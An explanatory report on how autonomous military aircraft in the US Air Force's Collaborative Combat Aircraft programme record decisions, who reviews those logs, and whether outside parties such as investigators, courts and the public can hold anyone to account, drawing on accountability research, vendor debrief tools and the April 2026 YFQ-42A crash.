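# Decision Logs of Autonomous Military Aircraft: Who Records, Who Reviews, and Whether Outsiders Can Hold Anyone to Account

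## What is a decision log, and who has reason to read one?

An autonomous military aircraft is one whose software, rather than a pilot on board or at a remote console, chooses how to carry out at least part of a mission. The uncrewed jets in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which fly alongside crewed fighters, are one example. During flight, the software can keep a decision log, which is a time-stamped record of what the autonomous system sensed, what it chose and what it then did.

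When a crewed aircraft does something odd, people can ask the pilot what they were trying to do, though the pilot may misremember or have reasons to distort the story. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to ask, so people have to rely on the record of the flight and on those who built the aircraft, set it up and sent it out. Whether an outsider can get a proper account of the flight depends on what the record contains, who holds it, and whether anyone has to answer questions about it.

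### One decision, followed through the software

In an invented case, an uncrewed jet flies north over a military training range at about 200 metres a second, 2.4 kilometres inside the range's western edge. Another aircraft appears ahead and to the right. The jet turns left, leaves the range, and comes so close to a light aircraft outside it that the pilot dives and breaks a wrist.

The turn began with sensor data. Radar, cameras, a satellite-navigation receiver and motion sensors each take measurements many times a second, and the aircraft can store these raw or keep only a processed summary, such as an object's bearing and range. Raw radar and video take up a lot of space, which is a reason to keep only the summary. But if the processing discarded a faint echo, nobody can learn from the summary that the echo existed.

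Tracking software then combines detections that seem to come from one object into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and speed, with a figure for the uncertainty. It also attaches a label such as "airliner" or "unknown aircraft". The label often comes from a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules a programmer wrote. The log can hold the track's number, the estimate, the label and the label's confidence figure.

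The planner then picks a manoeuvre. It is part of what engineers call mission autonomy, the software that decides how an uncrewed aircraft carries out its task, as distinct from the autopilot that keeps it flying. In one common design, the planner generates candidate manoeuvres, drops any that break a fixed rule, and gives each of the rest a penalty score. The score adds up penalties for things like passing close to another aircraft or wasting fuel, each multiplied by a weight that a person chose. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest score. A sparse log records only that choice, so a reader needs a fuller log, with every candidate and its score, to see how close the decision was or notice that a sensible option was missing from the candidates.

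The autopilot turns the chosen heading into a bank angle and a series of small control movements. The last stage is the actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces and the throttle. Sensors on the actuators measure how far each surface moved, so an engineer who has both the command and the measurement can tell a bad decision from a jammed aileron.

In plain fields, a log of the turn might look like this:

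| Time | Step | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11.2 | Sensing | Radar detection, bearing 041°, range 9.8 km |
| 14:02:11.5 | Tracking | Track 14 opened; label "unknown aircraft"; confidence 0.62 |
| 14:02:12.1 | Planning | Hold course: cost 8.1. Turn right: cost 6.4. Turn left to heading 310°: cost 3.9. Choice: turn left |
| 14:02:12.2 | Autopilot | Bank 35° left |
| 14:02:12.4 | Actuators | Left aileron: command 12.0°, measurement 11.6° |
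| 14:02:45.0 | Navigation | Position 900 m west of range boundary |

Even if every entry were accurate, a reader could still not tell why the planner's penalty for leaving the range was so low. A log like this also doesn't always show which part of the software caused a fault. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with 19 participants, looked at the software that lets cars recognise their surroundings. Seven of the 19 raised tracing problems, and interviewees described how hard it is to find the source of a fault when learned models and ordinary code work together. One said that a module may work by itself and produce strange behaviour only in combination with something else. The sample is small and comes from another industry, but an aircraft with a learned tracker and a hand-written planner also combines learned models with ordinary code.

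### Telemetry, decision log, audit trail, traceability

People use these four terms loosely, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

Telemetry is the stream of measurements a machine reports about itself, such as position, speed and link status. The aileron measurement and the final position in the table are telemetry. A decision log also records how the software interpreted its surroundings and what action it chose.

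An audit trail is a record kept so that someone other than its maker can reconstruct events and check that nothing was changed or left out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for a trail that is chronological and tamper-evident, and that records approvals and waivers alongside technical events. Readers can detect later changes to a tamper-evident record, though its design may not prevent them. A common way to detect changes is with a hash, a short code computed from a file. If any bit of the file changes, so does the hash.

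Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, software version, settings and people that produced it.

Suppose the jet in the example has telemetry and a decision log, but no traceability or audit trail. The planner applied no penalty for leaving the range because the map file on board had an old boundary, several kilometres further west. A technician had loaded that file from a laptop in the morning, and a supervisor had approved it by email. The log has no field for the map version, so nobody can trace the left turn back to the laptop. The log is also an ordinary file on the manufacturer's server, where an engineer could delete a row without leaving a mark, so it does not count as an audit trail. Sealing the file would fix that problem, but the map version would still be missing.

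Ojewale and colleagues describe similar cases for language models. In one hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's reviewers need to know which model version was live, what its settings were, and who had approved it. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. Reviewers may therefore be unable to reconstruct the timeline even if every file is accurate.

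Engineers also use "traceability" in an older, narrower sense, which a manufacturer can satisfy completely even if nobody knows which map the jet was using. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's software projects, requires managers to maintain links in both directions between requirements and the related hazards, design components, tests and defects. Under a rule like that, the jet's maker could point to a requirement to stay inside the range, the code that implements it, and a test that the code passed with the correct map loaded. Those links describe the software as designed, but they don't show what happened at 14:02 on a particular afternoon.

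Writers on AI systems mostly prefer the wider meaning. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a software agent that reads files and sends messages for its user, says that traceability goes beyond ordinary logging and that someone must be able to work out afterwards what information the agent used and which step introduced the error. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends traceability to development, testing, operation, users' behaviour and auditing, and adds that a system must support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation requires it.

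Even the wide meaning does not include a judgment of whether a decision was reasonable. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), on software engineering with AI agents, argues that standards promise a good deal but that nothing in the traced record settles whether those promises were kept. One definition covers how far each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing", and a design principle from the US standards agency NIST calls for the ability to trace security-relevant actions to whoever they were taken for. A complete trail would lead from the jet's turn to the supervisor's email, but somebody would still have to decide whether approving that map was reasonable.

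### Accountability needs someone to answer to

That further step is called accountability, and its most widely used definition comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defines it as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) applies this definition to AI, with developers, manufacturers, deployers and users as possible actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums.

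Each part of the definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. If the manufacturer put the jet's log on a public website, that would be transparency, which is not enough for accountability. Bovens calls openness an important precondition because it can give a forum information, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the matter. If the company briefed journalists by choice and could stop at any time, it would be under little or no obligation. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition, and some would require only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens includes consequences because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman with no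 power to punish can still be very effective in securing redress.

The aircraft cannot be the actor. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) explains that machines and software are usually what the records are about, while the one who answers must be a person or an organisation. A log's wording can blur this distinction, since an entry such as "Choice: turn left" reads like the act of an agent with reasons. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that people may blame systems that appear to give reasons for their decisions, which draws attention away from the developers. The argument rests on earlier research on blame in settings such as bail decisions, medicine and self-driving cars, and was not tested on logs, but it is at least a reason to word them carefully.

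Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, has also done most to explain how records relate to accountability. Kroll writes in the 2020 chapter that "records alone do not provide accountability", and that records do little for it if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll adds that traceability must establish how a system worked, and how and why it was made, and so connect the mechanical record to the aims of whoever governs the system. On this view, traceability gives a forum something to ask about, but it cannot create the forum or compel anyone to appear before it.

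Kroll's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine on a standby unit crashed while trying to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The active unit was running the same computation and crashed almost at once. The guidance software treated the bad data that followed as a real deviation from course and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The rocket veered, the boosters tore away and the self-destruct mechanism fired, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The failure can be traced to a single number conversion in a routine the rocket no longer needed after liftoff. Yet no individual or part of the development team was held directly responsible, because programmers, designers, test engineers and managers had each handled their own part. Kroll does not regard that as a failure in every respect, because the European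 Space Agency was plainly responsible as an organisation and engineering practice changed.

Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account without establishing which employee did what. It can also hold the person at the top to account and leave the rest to internal discipline, or judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally far more adequate. These options require very different records. A court that fines the jet's manufacturer as a company may need little more than proof that the jet left the range and did harm. It would need records of what each person did to treat the technician, the supervisor and whoever set the planner's cost weights fairly.

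### The readers and their questions

Kroll argues that the best way to choose which records to keep is to first work out what oversight is necessary. For an autonomous aircraft, that means starting with the people who might read the log.

| Reader | Question | What the reader would want to know about the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What should I fix? | The costs of all candidates, and enough raw sensor data to run the case again |
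| Pilot or commander | Can I rely on it? | How often the jet turns like this, and in what conditions |
| Customer | Did I get what I bought? | Whether the contract required the jet to respect boundaries, and how the whole fleet performs |
| Investigator | What caused this? | The map version, the light aircraft's path, and proof that the log is complete |
| Court or injured person | Who is answerable? | Who approved the map and the flight, and what duty each of them had |
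| Public | Is this being done lawfully? | What rules govern such flights, and whether anyone independent checks them |

Of the three readers, the engineer can come closest to answering their question from the log in the example. The commander, who cares more about the next hundred flights than about this one, learns much less from it, and the person with the broken wrist learns almost nothing.

The customer is the armed force or government that buys and operates the aircraft. It is separate from the manufacturer and has good reason to check the manufacturer's claims, so the manufacturer can truthfully say that someone else reviews its records. But the customer is also inside the chain of command, since its technician loaded the map and its officer approved the flight. Bovens observes that people in the middle of a hierarchy are both forum and actor, because they question the people below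 them and answer to the people above. When the jet hurts somebody on the ground or in another aircraft, the customer is one of the parties that must explain what happened, so its satisfaction with the log is not enough for an outside party. An outside party is anyone who neither built nor operates the system but has a claim to an account of it, such as an independent investigator, a legislature, a court, an injured person or the public.

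Outside parties are also likely to judge the same conduct differently from one another, because they usually want different information and apply different standards. A court could find the jet's flight lawful while a parliamentary committee thought it reckless. Bovens distinguishes five kinds of outside party: political forums such as parliaments, voters and the press; courts; auditors and inspectors; professional peers; and interest groups and other stakeholders. Interest groups are in the weakest position, because many of them have no power to judge or to impose consequences.

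Few of these readers need the raw file. Kroll compares full disclosure to telling an adversary which guard procedures a military base will use on which day, and prefers to let a designated overseer see what the public cannot. For this to work, the overseer and everyone who relies on the overseer's judgement must be able to tell that the records are accurate and unaltered. If the jet's maker could edit the log before handing it over, the injured pilot would have no reason to trust even an honest investigator's findings.

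## Who records and reviews the behaviour of autonomous military aircraft now?

In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the people who review flights work for the Air Force or for the companies that built the aircraft and its software. Software engineers have the most developed review tools, and pilots are trying out a prototype of their own. Everyone else must rely on press releases, interviews and conference panels.

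### What the engineers can see

Shield AI, a San Diego company with about 1,000 employees, makes Hivemind, one of the mission-autonomy packages competing for use on these aircraft. Hivemind Pilot runs on board, and developers write and test the software in a separate environment, Hivemind Forge. Forge includes Foxglove, a commercial display tool whose maker, also called Foxglove, describes how Shield AI uses it in a customer story on its website.

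Engineers use the tool to inspect behaviour trees, agent settings, critical events and the software's internal state. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that the software works through repeatedly to decide what to do next. In the invented example of the jet that turned left out of its training range, one branch might check for nearby traffic and another for the range boundary, and an engineer could see which branch led to the turn. Agent settings are values that people choose for each aircraft, and could include the planner's penalty weights. A critical event might be the loss of a data link. Internal state is whatever the software holds in memory at a given moment, such as the position it has stored for the range boundary.

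An engineer could have explained the left turn within minutes by looking at that stored boundary, if someone had built a display for it. Shield AI's engineers build their own panels for particular missions, so viewers see what an engineer chose to show.

Before Forge, according to Foxglove, developers reviewed logs hours after a flight, using improvised tools. Now they can watch the software's decisions live. If Hivemind changes altitude during a resupply test, developers see the reason immediately, and they can adjust the software and fly again the same day. Watching live requires a working data link, but Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, writes on Shield AI's behalf that Hivemind can carry on where "the datalink goes dark". After such a flight, reviewers would have only what the aircraft had stored on board. Foxglove does not specify how much that is, or how long anyone keeps it.

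Foxglove also claims that every Hivemind deployment ships with the tool, for American and allied customers, in laboratories, test flights and field operations. Its examples of users include a military developer checking that sensors line up, a test pilot reviewing decision traces, and a mission lead reading logs after a flight. If that is accurate, customers can read the records without help from a Shield AI engineer.

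All of this comes from a vendor's undated advertisement, which shows what Shield AI offers its customers but not how well the tool works. Every quotation is from one senior engineer at Shield AI. The longest example describes how a fleet of aircraft "could" share out a search area. Foxglove reports no trial in which a pilot who had not written the software tried to find out why an aircraft did something, and no count of how often users got the right answer. It is also unclear whether displays like these would help anyone outside the company and the armed force.

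### Why pilots wanted something else

At a symposium on 25 February 2026, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen described how his Air Force unit had reviewed demonstrations of mission autonomy. Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which is working out how to use Collaborative Combat Aircraft before the production aircraft arrive. He said that after the demonstrations the unit had software engineers "looking at code and looking at results", Pflughoeft reported for *Aerospace America*. The unit soon decided that this would not work for pilots. "We can't have the dude in the corner searching through the code," Jensen said.

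A debrief is the meeting after a flight in which the crew establishes what happened, why, and what to change. In the Air & Space Forces Association's panel transcript, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Jensen describes looking a wingman in the eye, asking why they did something at a particular moment, and then asking why again until the root cause is clear, which may be an error of perception, decision or execution.

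When the jet turned left, its radar had found the other aircraft and its aileron moved as commanded, so the error was in the decision, not in perception or execution. Tracing that error to the old map means asking why two or three more times. An engineer with the code could do this, but each answer might take a long search while a room of pilots waited, and it would be in terms the pilots don't use.

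Jensen's remark shows that in early 2026, when mission autonomy software from two companies was already flying, Air Force operators still depended on engineers to tell them what the software had done. Jensen did not name the tools the engineers were using, so the remark is not evidence that Foxglove failed.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter and CCA acquisition, was on the same panel and treated the debrief as part of what the Air Force has to buy, alongside the aircraft and its mission autonomy. He said that staff at a mission-autonomy laboratory were still learning which commands, and which parts of the software's logic, they could extract for a debrief.

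Other remarks from the panel suggest that such a record would have to include everyone who deals with the aircraft, or it could not show whose instruction the aircraft was following. A pilot in a crewed fighter directs the aircraft from a tablet over a data link, but Jensen expects no single operator to stay in charge of it. Dozens of people may deal with one aircraft in a day.

The software may change just as often. On the day before the panel, Anduril's prototype flew under Hivemind and then switched to a second mission-autonomy package without landing. Ideally, Jensen would send a complaint to the vendor after the debrief and find a corrected version loaded the next morning, though that "might be a little ways off". Two logs from the same aircraft on consecutive days could then record the behaviour of different software, and a reader would need the software version to know that.

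Helfrich also said that when the Air Force first brought in pilots to help design the tablet display, they wanted every piece of information and control over every detail. They asked for less as they grew comfortable with the software. Having less to watch and control probably reduces their workload, but it also means that the pilot will have seen less of what the aircraft was doing, so the debrief will depend more on the record.

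### ARCADE, an assistant for the debrief

Jensen told the panel that the ideal would be a language model that could explain what the autonomous system did at a given time and place, and why. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, is building a tool close to this, called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine). ARCADE analyses information from before the mission and data from the flight, and pilots can ask it questions. The laboratory delivered a prototype to Jensen's unit for user testing in early July 2026.

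The idea for ARCADE grew out of an internal research project on after-action explanations. The project's leaders had met an Air Force unit that flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, and learned how much pilots rely on debriefs to work better together. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the ARCADE team, says the aim is to let pilots query an aircraft's data as if its pilot "was sitting in the debrief room". He accepts that pilots could find the same answers by studying the raw data closely, but ARCADE saves time because a debrief can involve dozens of questions.

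The intended users are the experimental unit's pilots for now and, eventually, crews across the Air Force, in training and in the field. The laboratory does not mention accident investigators or anyone outside the service.

ARCADE's programme lead, Andrew Heier, acknowledges that, like public language models, it can be biased and can hallucinate, producing fluent but false statements. He says these problems are especially hard to solve because commercial models don't use the language of Air Force pilots. The laboratory says the team has made "novel AI advances" against these problems, but its account includes no description of the advances and no error rate.

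A pilot who doubts one of ARCADE's answers can check it against the flight data. Checking every answer would use up the time ARCADE was supposed to save, so pilots will check some and trust the rest. It is hard to know how far anyone can rely on a generated explanation of a machine's reasons. ARCADE's answers are interpretations of the log, so nobody could check them later if the Air Force kept only the answers.

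The Air Force is also working on its own debrief software. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), a set of Air Force slides from June, lists a "mission debrief MVP" (minimum viable product) among additions to government software for autonomous aircraft. The slides give no details of what it displays.

### Four sets of hands on one flight

An investigator who wanted the records of a CCA flight would have to ask several organisations, because the Air Force buys the aircraft and the mission-autonomy software separately. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned set of rules for how the parts exchange messages, makes this possible. Any mission-autonomy package that follows the rules should run on any aircraft that follows them.

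According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, meaning the autopilot and the other software that keeps the aircraft flying safely. A separate provider writes the mission autonomy, which the manufacturer then installs in the aircraft. The last column of the table below is inferred from this division of work, not taken from a published allocation of records.

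| Part | Who is responsible | What its records could show about the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and autopilot | General Atomics or Anduril | Bank angle, aileron commands and measurements |
| Mission autonomy | Anduril, Collins Aerospace or Shield AI | Tracks, candidate manoeuvres and their costs, the boundary in use |
| Messages between the two | Air Force owns the standard; the manufacturer integrates the parts | The order to turn left, and when the autopilot received it |
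| Operators and mission planning | Air Force | Who gave which instruction, and who loaded and approved the map |

None of the record holders in this table could explain the turn alone. General Atomics could prove that its autopilot obeyed the order, and the mission-autonomy company could prove that its planner chose the best-scoring option on the map it had. The mistake would be in the records listed in the Air Force's row.

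Anduril and Shield AI are also rivals, now competing for the same mission-autonomy contract. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, one of the two prototypes, and was responsible for installing Shield AI's Hivemind in it. Anduril also sells Lattice, the software that took over from Hivemind in the mid-flight switch. If an Anduril aircraft flew badly under Hivemind, Anduril would hold some of the evidence about whether the aircraft or Shield AI's software was to blame.

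The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes contracts in which operators' feedback and combat performance help determine what a mission-autonomy vendor earns. The vendor receives its full licence fee only if its product meets the operators' needs. Operators will form some of their views in debriefs, so a vendor that supplies both the software and the tool for reading its decisions has some influence over the evidence its customer uses to judge it. This gives the Air Force a reason to want a debrief tool from someone else, though it doesn't prove bad faith. ARCADE, at least, comes from a laboratory that is not one of the competing vendors.

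#### What is public about formats and data rights

A common message standard could make the records much easier for outsiders to read. If one company's software sends another's an order to turn left in a published format, an investigator can decode the order without either company's private tools. The U.S. Air Force has put A-GRA online for anyone to use, as it announced in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), a broader standard for command messages between machines, has been public since January.

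Message standards do not guarantee a complete record, however. They cover only what passes between components, and the planner's rejected options and their scores may never leave the planner. They also do not require anyone to keep the messages. Liu and Noble report that programmes using the common UCI format, including CCA, develop their own extensions, so messages need translation between systems. The Air Force plans to reduce this problem with a shared core of messages in the next version.

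Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the Air Force's overview of the standard, covers competition, cost and swapping software between aircraft. It does not cover the format of stored logs, how long to keep them or who owns them, although the detailed specification may cover these. The standard for ground systems is less advanced. In May 2026 the page for Open Arsenal's *Terrestrial Government Reference Architecture (T-GRA)*, which covers mission planning and maintenance systems, still had a notice to check back later. In the invented case, the technician's old map would have entered the aircraft through a system of this kind.

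There is even less public evidence on data rights, the legal permissions that let the government use a contractor's technical data or pass it on to others. The Air Force's announcement of the CCA contracts covers licences, fees and compliance with A-GRA, but not who owns the flight data, who stores it, or whether the Air Force may give a vendor's decision logs to an investigator or a court. The contracts themselves may specify all of this.

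The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that staff on weapon programmes don't always plan properly for the data rights they need. It covered repairs and maintenance, not decision logs or Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in particular. But if the Air Force can fail to secure the manual for an aircraft, it could also fail to secure the right to share the aircraft's logs.

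The Air Force will probably change vendors over the life of the fleet. It can order licences from any of six companies over six years. If it drops a vendor in 2027 and someone sues in 2029 over a 2026 flight, that vendor's logs will be useful only if somebody has kept both the files and the means to read them.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

So far the programme has had one well-publicised test of how it accounts for a failure. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A built by General Atomics crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. In its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), released the same day, General Atomics said it had paused flight tests and was gathering data to find the root cause. It declined to speculate about what had happened.

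General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and the company published the result on 21 May in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The aircraft was a total loss, and the review traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and "technical authorities", whom it did not name, endorsed the changes. A company spokesman told Defense One that flights had resumed the day before, 44 days after the crash (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*).

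The company's president, David Alexander, gave a little more detail in June, in an interview at the Berlin air show for *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The fault lay in a new autopilot for fighter-like manoeuvres. It had flown about 43 sorties, compared with close to 700,000 for General Atomics' standard autopilot, which flies long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," Alexander said.

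The new autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion. It starts from the motion the aircraft should make and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work out the control movements that would produce it. The model needs the correct weight and centre of gravity, the point where the aircraft would balance. If either is wrong, the autopilot can move the controls too far or not far enough, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

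That explains why such an error is dangerous, but General Atomics did not publish an account of what this aircraft did in its last seconds. Its release came with no investigation report, flight data or timeline. The company did not say whether the software calculated a wrong value from good measurements or a person loaded a wrong figure before the flight, and different people would be responsible in each case. Nor did it explain why earlier tests had missed the fault or what the software change was. Outsiders can trace the Ariane 5 rocket's failure to the conversion of a single number, but here they have only a clause in a press release to go on.

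There is no sign that the review got the cause wrong. The aircraft returned to flight, and the speed of the repair suggests that the engineers had good enough data to find the fault. The system worked in the sense that its records let the makers fix the aircraft.

But both reviewers had a stake in the outcome. General Atomics was competing for a production contract, and the Air Force wanted to keep a fast programme on schedule. Helfrich told Defense One that the response to the crash validated the Air Force's approach of accepting risk in testing to field the aircraft sooner. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026), published four weeks after the return to flight, Helfrich said that the crash had not influenced the decision to give General Atomics its contract. Outsiders cannot check either statement against the data. Whether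 the Air Force owes the public a fuller account depends on US rules for investigating military accidents.

#### Autopilot and mission autonomy

The published cause of this crash involves no tactical choice, so it would be a mistake to classify the crash as an AI pilot losing control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission autonomy that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were developing. General Atomics did not state whether any mission autonomy was running on the flight.

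The distinction affects which records investigators need. If the autopilot was using the wrong aircraft weight, a full log of the mission autonomy, including every behaviour tree and rejected manoeuvre, could look normal until impact. Investigators of a crash like this one need the autopilot's inputs and calculations and the measured movement of the control surfaces. For the left turn out of the training range, they would need the mission autonomy log instead, because the autopilot followed the planner's instructions. Nobody can tell which company's records will matter until the cause is known, so both sets have to survive.

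It also affects who checks software changes. After the crash, technical authorities had to approve the new autopilot software before the aircraft could fly again. A selling point of A-GRA is that the Air Force can update mission software without affecting airworthiness, the official judgement that an aircraft is safe to fly. This separation is sensible because a new tactic should not be able to break the flight controls. But it may also mean that the software controlling where the aircraft goes and what it does there can be changed quickly, with less outside scrutiny than the flight-control software.

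### Where the programme stands in December 2026

In June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to produce these aircraft, and it expects at least 150 by the end of the decade. In September, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In USAF's Plans* (Trevithick, 2026) reported a larger target of at least 500 by 2032, and the Air Force's long-term figure is about 1,000. *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman effort* (Novelly, 2026) reports that up to six designs could go forward in the programme's next round, whose concept phase may finish by May 2027.

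The Air Force has not yet chosen a primary provider of mission autonomy. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are in the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to keep one or two of them for the second phase and pick a primary provider by summer 2027. It also plans a large fly-off at the three-year point, when it may change its choice. Any rule about what the mission autonomy must log would be easiest to impose while the vendors are still competing.

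Both prototypes have now fired missiles. Anduril's did so in July, and in November the YFQ-42A, which General Atomics now calls Vengeance, launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported on 1 December that both shot at digital targets in closed airspace over the Mojave Desert. Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that "with every test, we execute, debrief and move closer" to giving the capability to the troops.

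Both aircraft are due to take part this month in Emerald Flag, an exercise the Air Force will use to assess them and work out how they fit with the rest of the force. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes before the exercise, but would "provide limited details" afterwards. General Atomics declined to comment on what it had learned from the missile shot.

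## Do tools built for engineers answer outsiders' questions?

The public knows the cause of the YFQ-42A crash only from a press release. Giving outsiders the same logs as the engineers, and the same software for reading them, would help only if software built to find faults also helps answer questions about responsibility. No published study seems to have tested this on military aircraft. The closest evidence comes from fields such as lending, insurance, medicine and news, where researchers have studied who reads the explanations that software teams produce.

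### Who has used explanation tools since 2020

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out who used explanations of machine-learning models, and what for. They focused on explanations of single results, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant.

About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use such tools. Most struggled to work out why their models did badly on certain inputs and wanted help with that, though some also hoped to satisfy regulators or answer customers' complaints. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. About half were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

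Engineers were the main readers. They used the tools to check or debug a model before release, most often with a method called feature importance, which scores how much each input contributed to a result. Of the eight selected uses the paper lists, five were for engineers, three were for other staff, such as loan officers or content moderators, and none was for the borrower.

Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. The explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, partly because models learn coincidental patterns. Some took too long to compute, and some could leak private data. Many organisations had also never decided what they wanted an explanation for. In one insurance project, the organisation wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow. When the team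 let it run, many of the past customers it identified were outliers who had influenced everybody's price. That might help an engineer looking for unusual data, but it would tell a customer very little about their own premium.

Most of the organisations in the second set of interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. They probably cared more about explaining themselves than the average company does, and even they rarely explained anything to outsiders.

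In a follow-up the same year, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) reported on a closed one-day workshop with 33 participants from five countries: 15 machine learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. They wrote that explanation tools were not making models transparent to external stakeholders. One policymaker called the technical community's definition of explainability "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's internals without a clear purpose. They also warned about explanations made specially for outsiders, since researchers had shown that people can manipulate feature-importance scores to fool users and hide unfairness.

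All of that is six years old, and the tools have changed a great deal since. But *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, September 2026) reports the same pattern in 15 interviews with staff who build article recommendation systems at nine news organisations, including the BBC and the *Los Angeles Times*. None of the organisations reported using a formal explanation algorithm, and engineers mostly debugged by hand. Three organisations had built internal dashboards to show editors what the system was doing, but readers got little or no explanation. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year.

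A reader who gets a dull article has little reason to ask why, so the lack of demand is weak evidence about people hurt by an aircraft. The dashboards are more relevant because they show that engineers can make their data useful to colleagues who don't write code. But editors work for the organisation and can ask for what they need, so they are in much the same position as the armed force that buys an aircraft.

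*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) partly qualifies this pattern. It reports a survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods, about 70% of them academics. When asked who their explanations were for, 62% named machine-learning specialists, 50% experts in other fields and 29% non-experts (they could choose more than one). Many respondents, then, at least intended their explanations for people other than engineers. However, only 9% were trying to comply with regulations, 12% had run a user study, and 44% said they had trouble explaining results to end users.

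Engineers could write a separate version for outsiders, but they may not be good at it. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students, most of whom had experience in data science or software, to explain an AI eye-screening device. The researchers assessed how well the explanations would suit nurses and patients, and judged that 88% would probably make no sense to anyone without machine-learning expertise. One participant printed a list of numbers for the pixels along the top edge of the image. In a second experiment, the researchers graded students on following a written policy on clear explanations. Compliance rose, but most explanations were still unsuitable for patients.

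The participants had no medical colleagues to consult, and researchers rather than patients judged the results. Even so, a rule requiring an aircraft manufacturer to "explain clearly" would probably achieve little by itself. Nahar and colleagues also note that end users tend not to want technical detail and would rather know that a model was involved, what data it used and whether a third party had audited it.

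### The case for one shared record

If an aircraft's maker kept a detailed log for its engineers and a simpler one for investigators, different code would write each log. The two would eventually disagree, perhaps because an update changed how one of them rounded positions near a boundary, and lawyers could then argue about which to believe. Engineers would also notice when something was missing from their own log because they would use it every day, while the investigators' log might go unread until an accident.

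*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024. It involved an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps the arms lift. Two other volunteers then investigated the accident using interviews and a purpose-built recorder, which stored 12 readings a second. A minor fault that day kept the recorder from capturing any data from the muscle sensors. It's only a guess that daily use would have exposed the fault earlier, but engineers who depended on the recorder would have had more chances to find it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a 2022 draft standard for such recorders, proposes using one recorder to help investigators, support debugging and let a robot answer users who ask why it did something.

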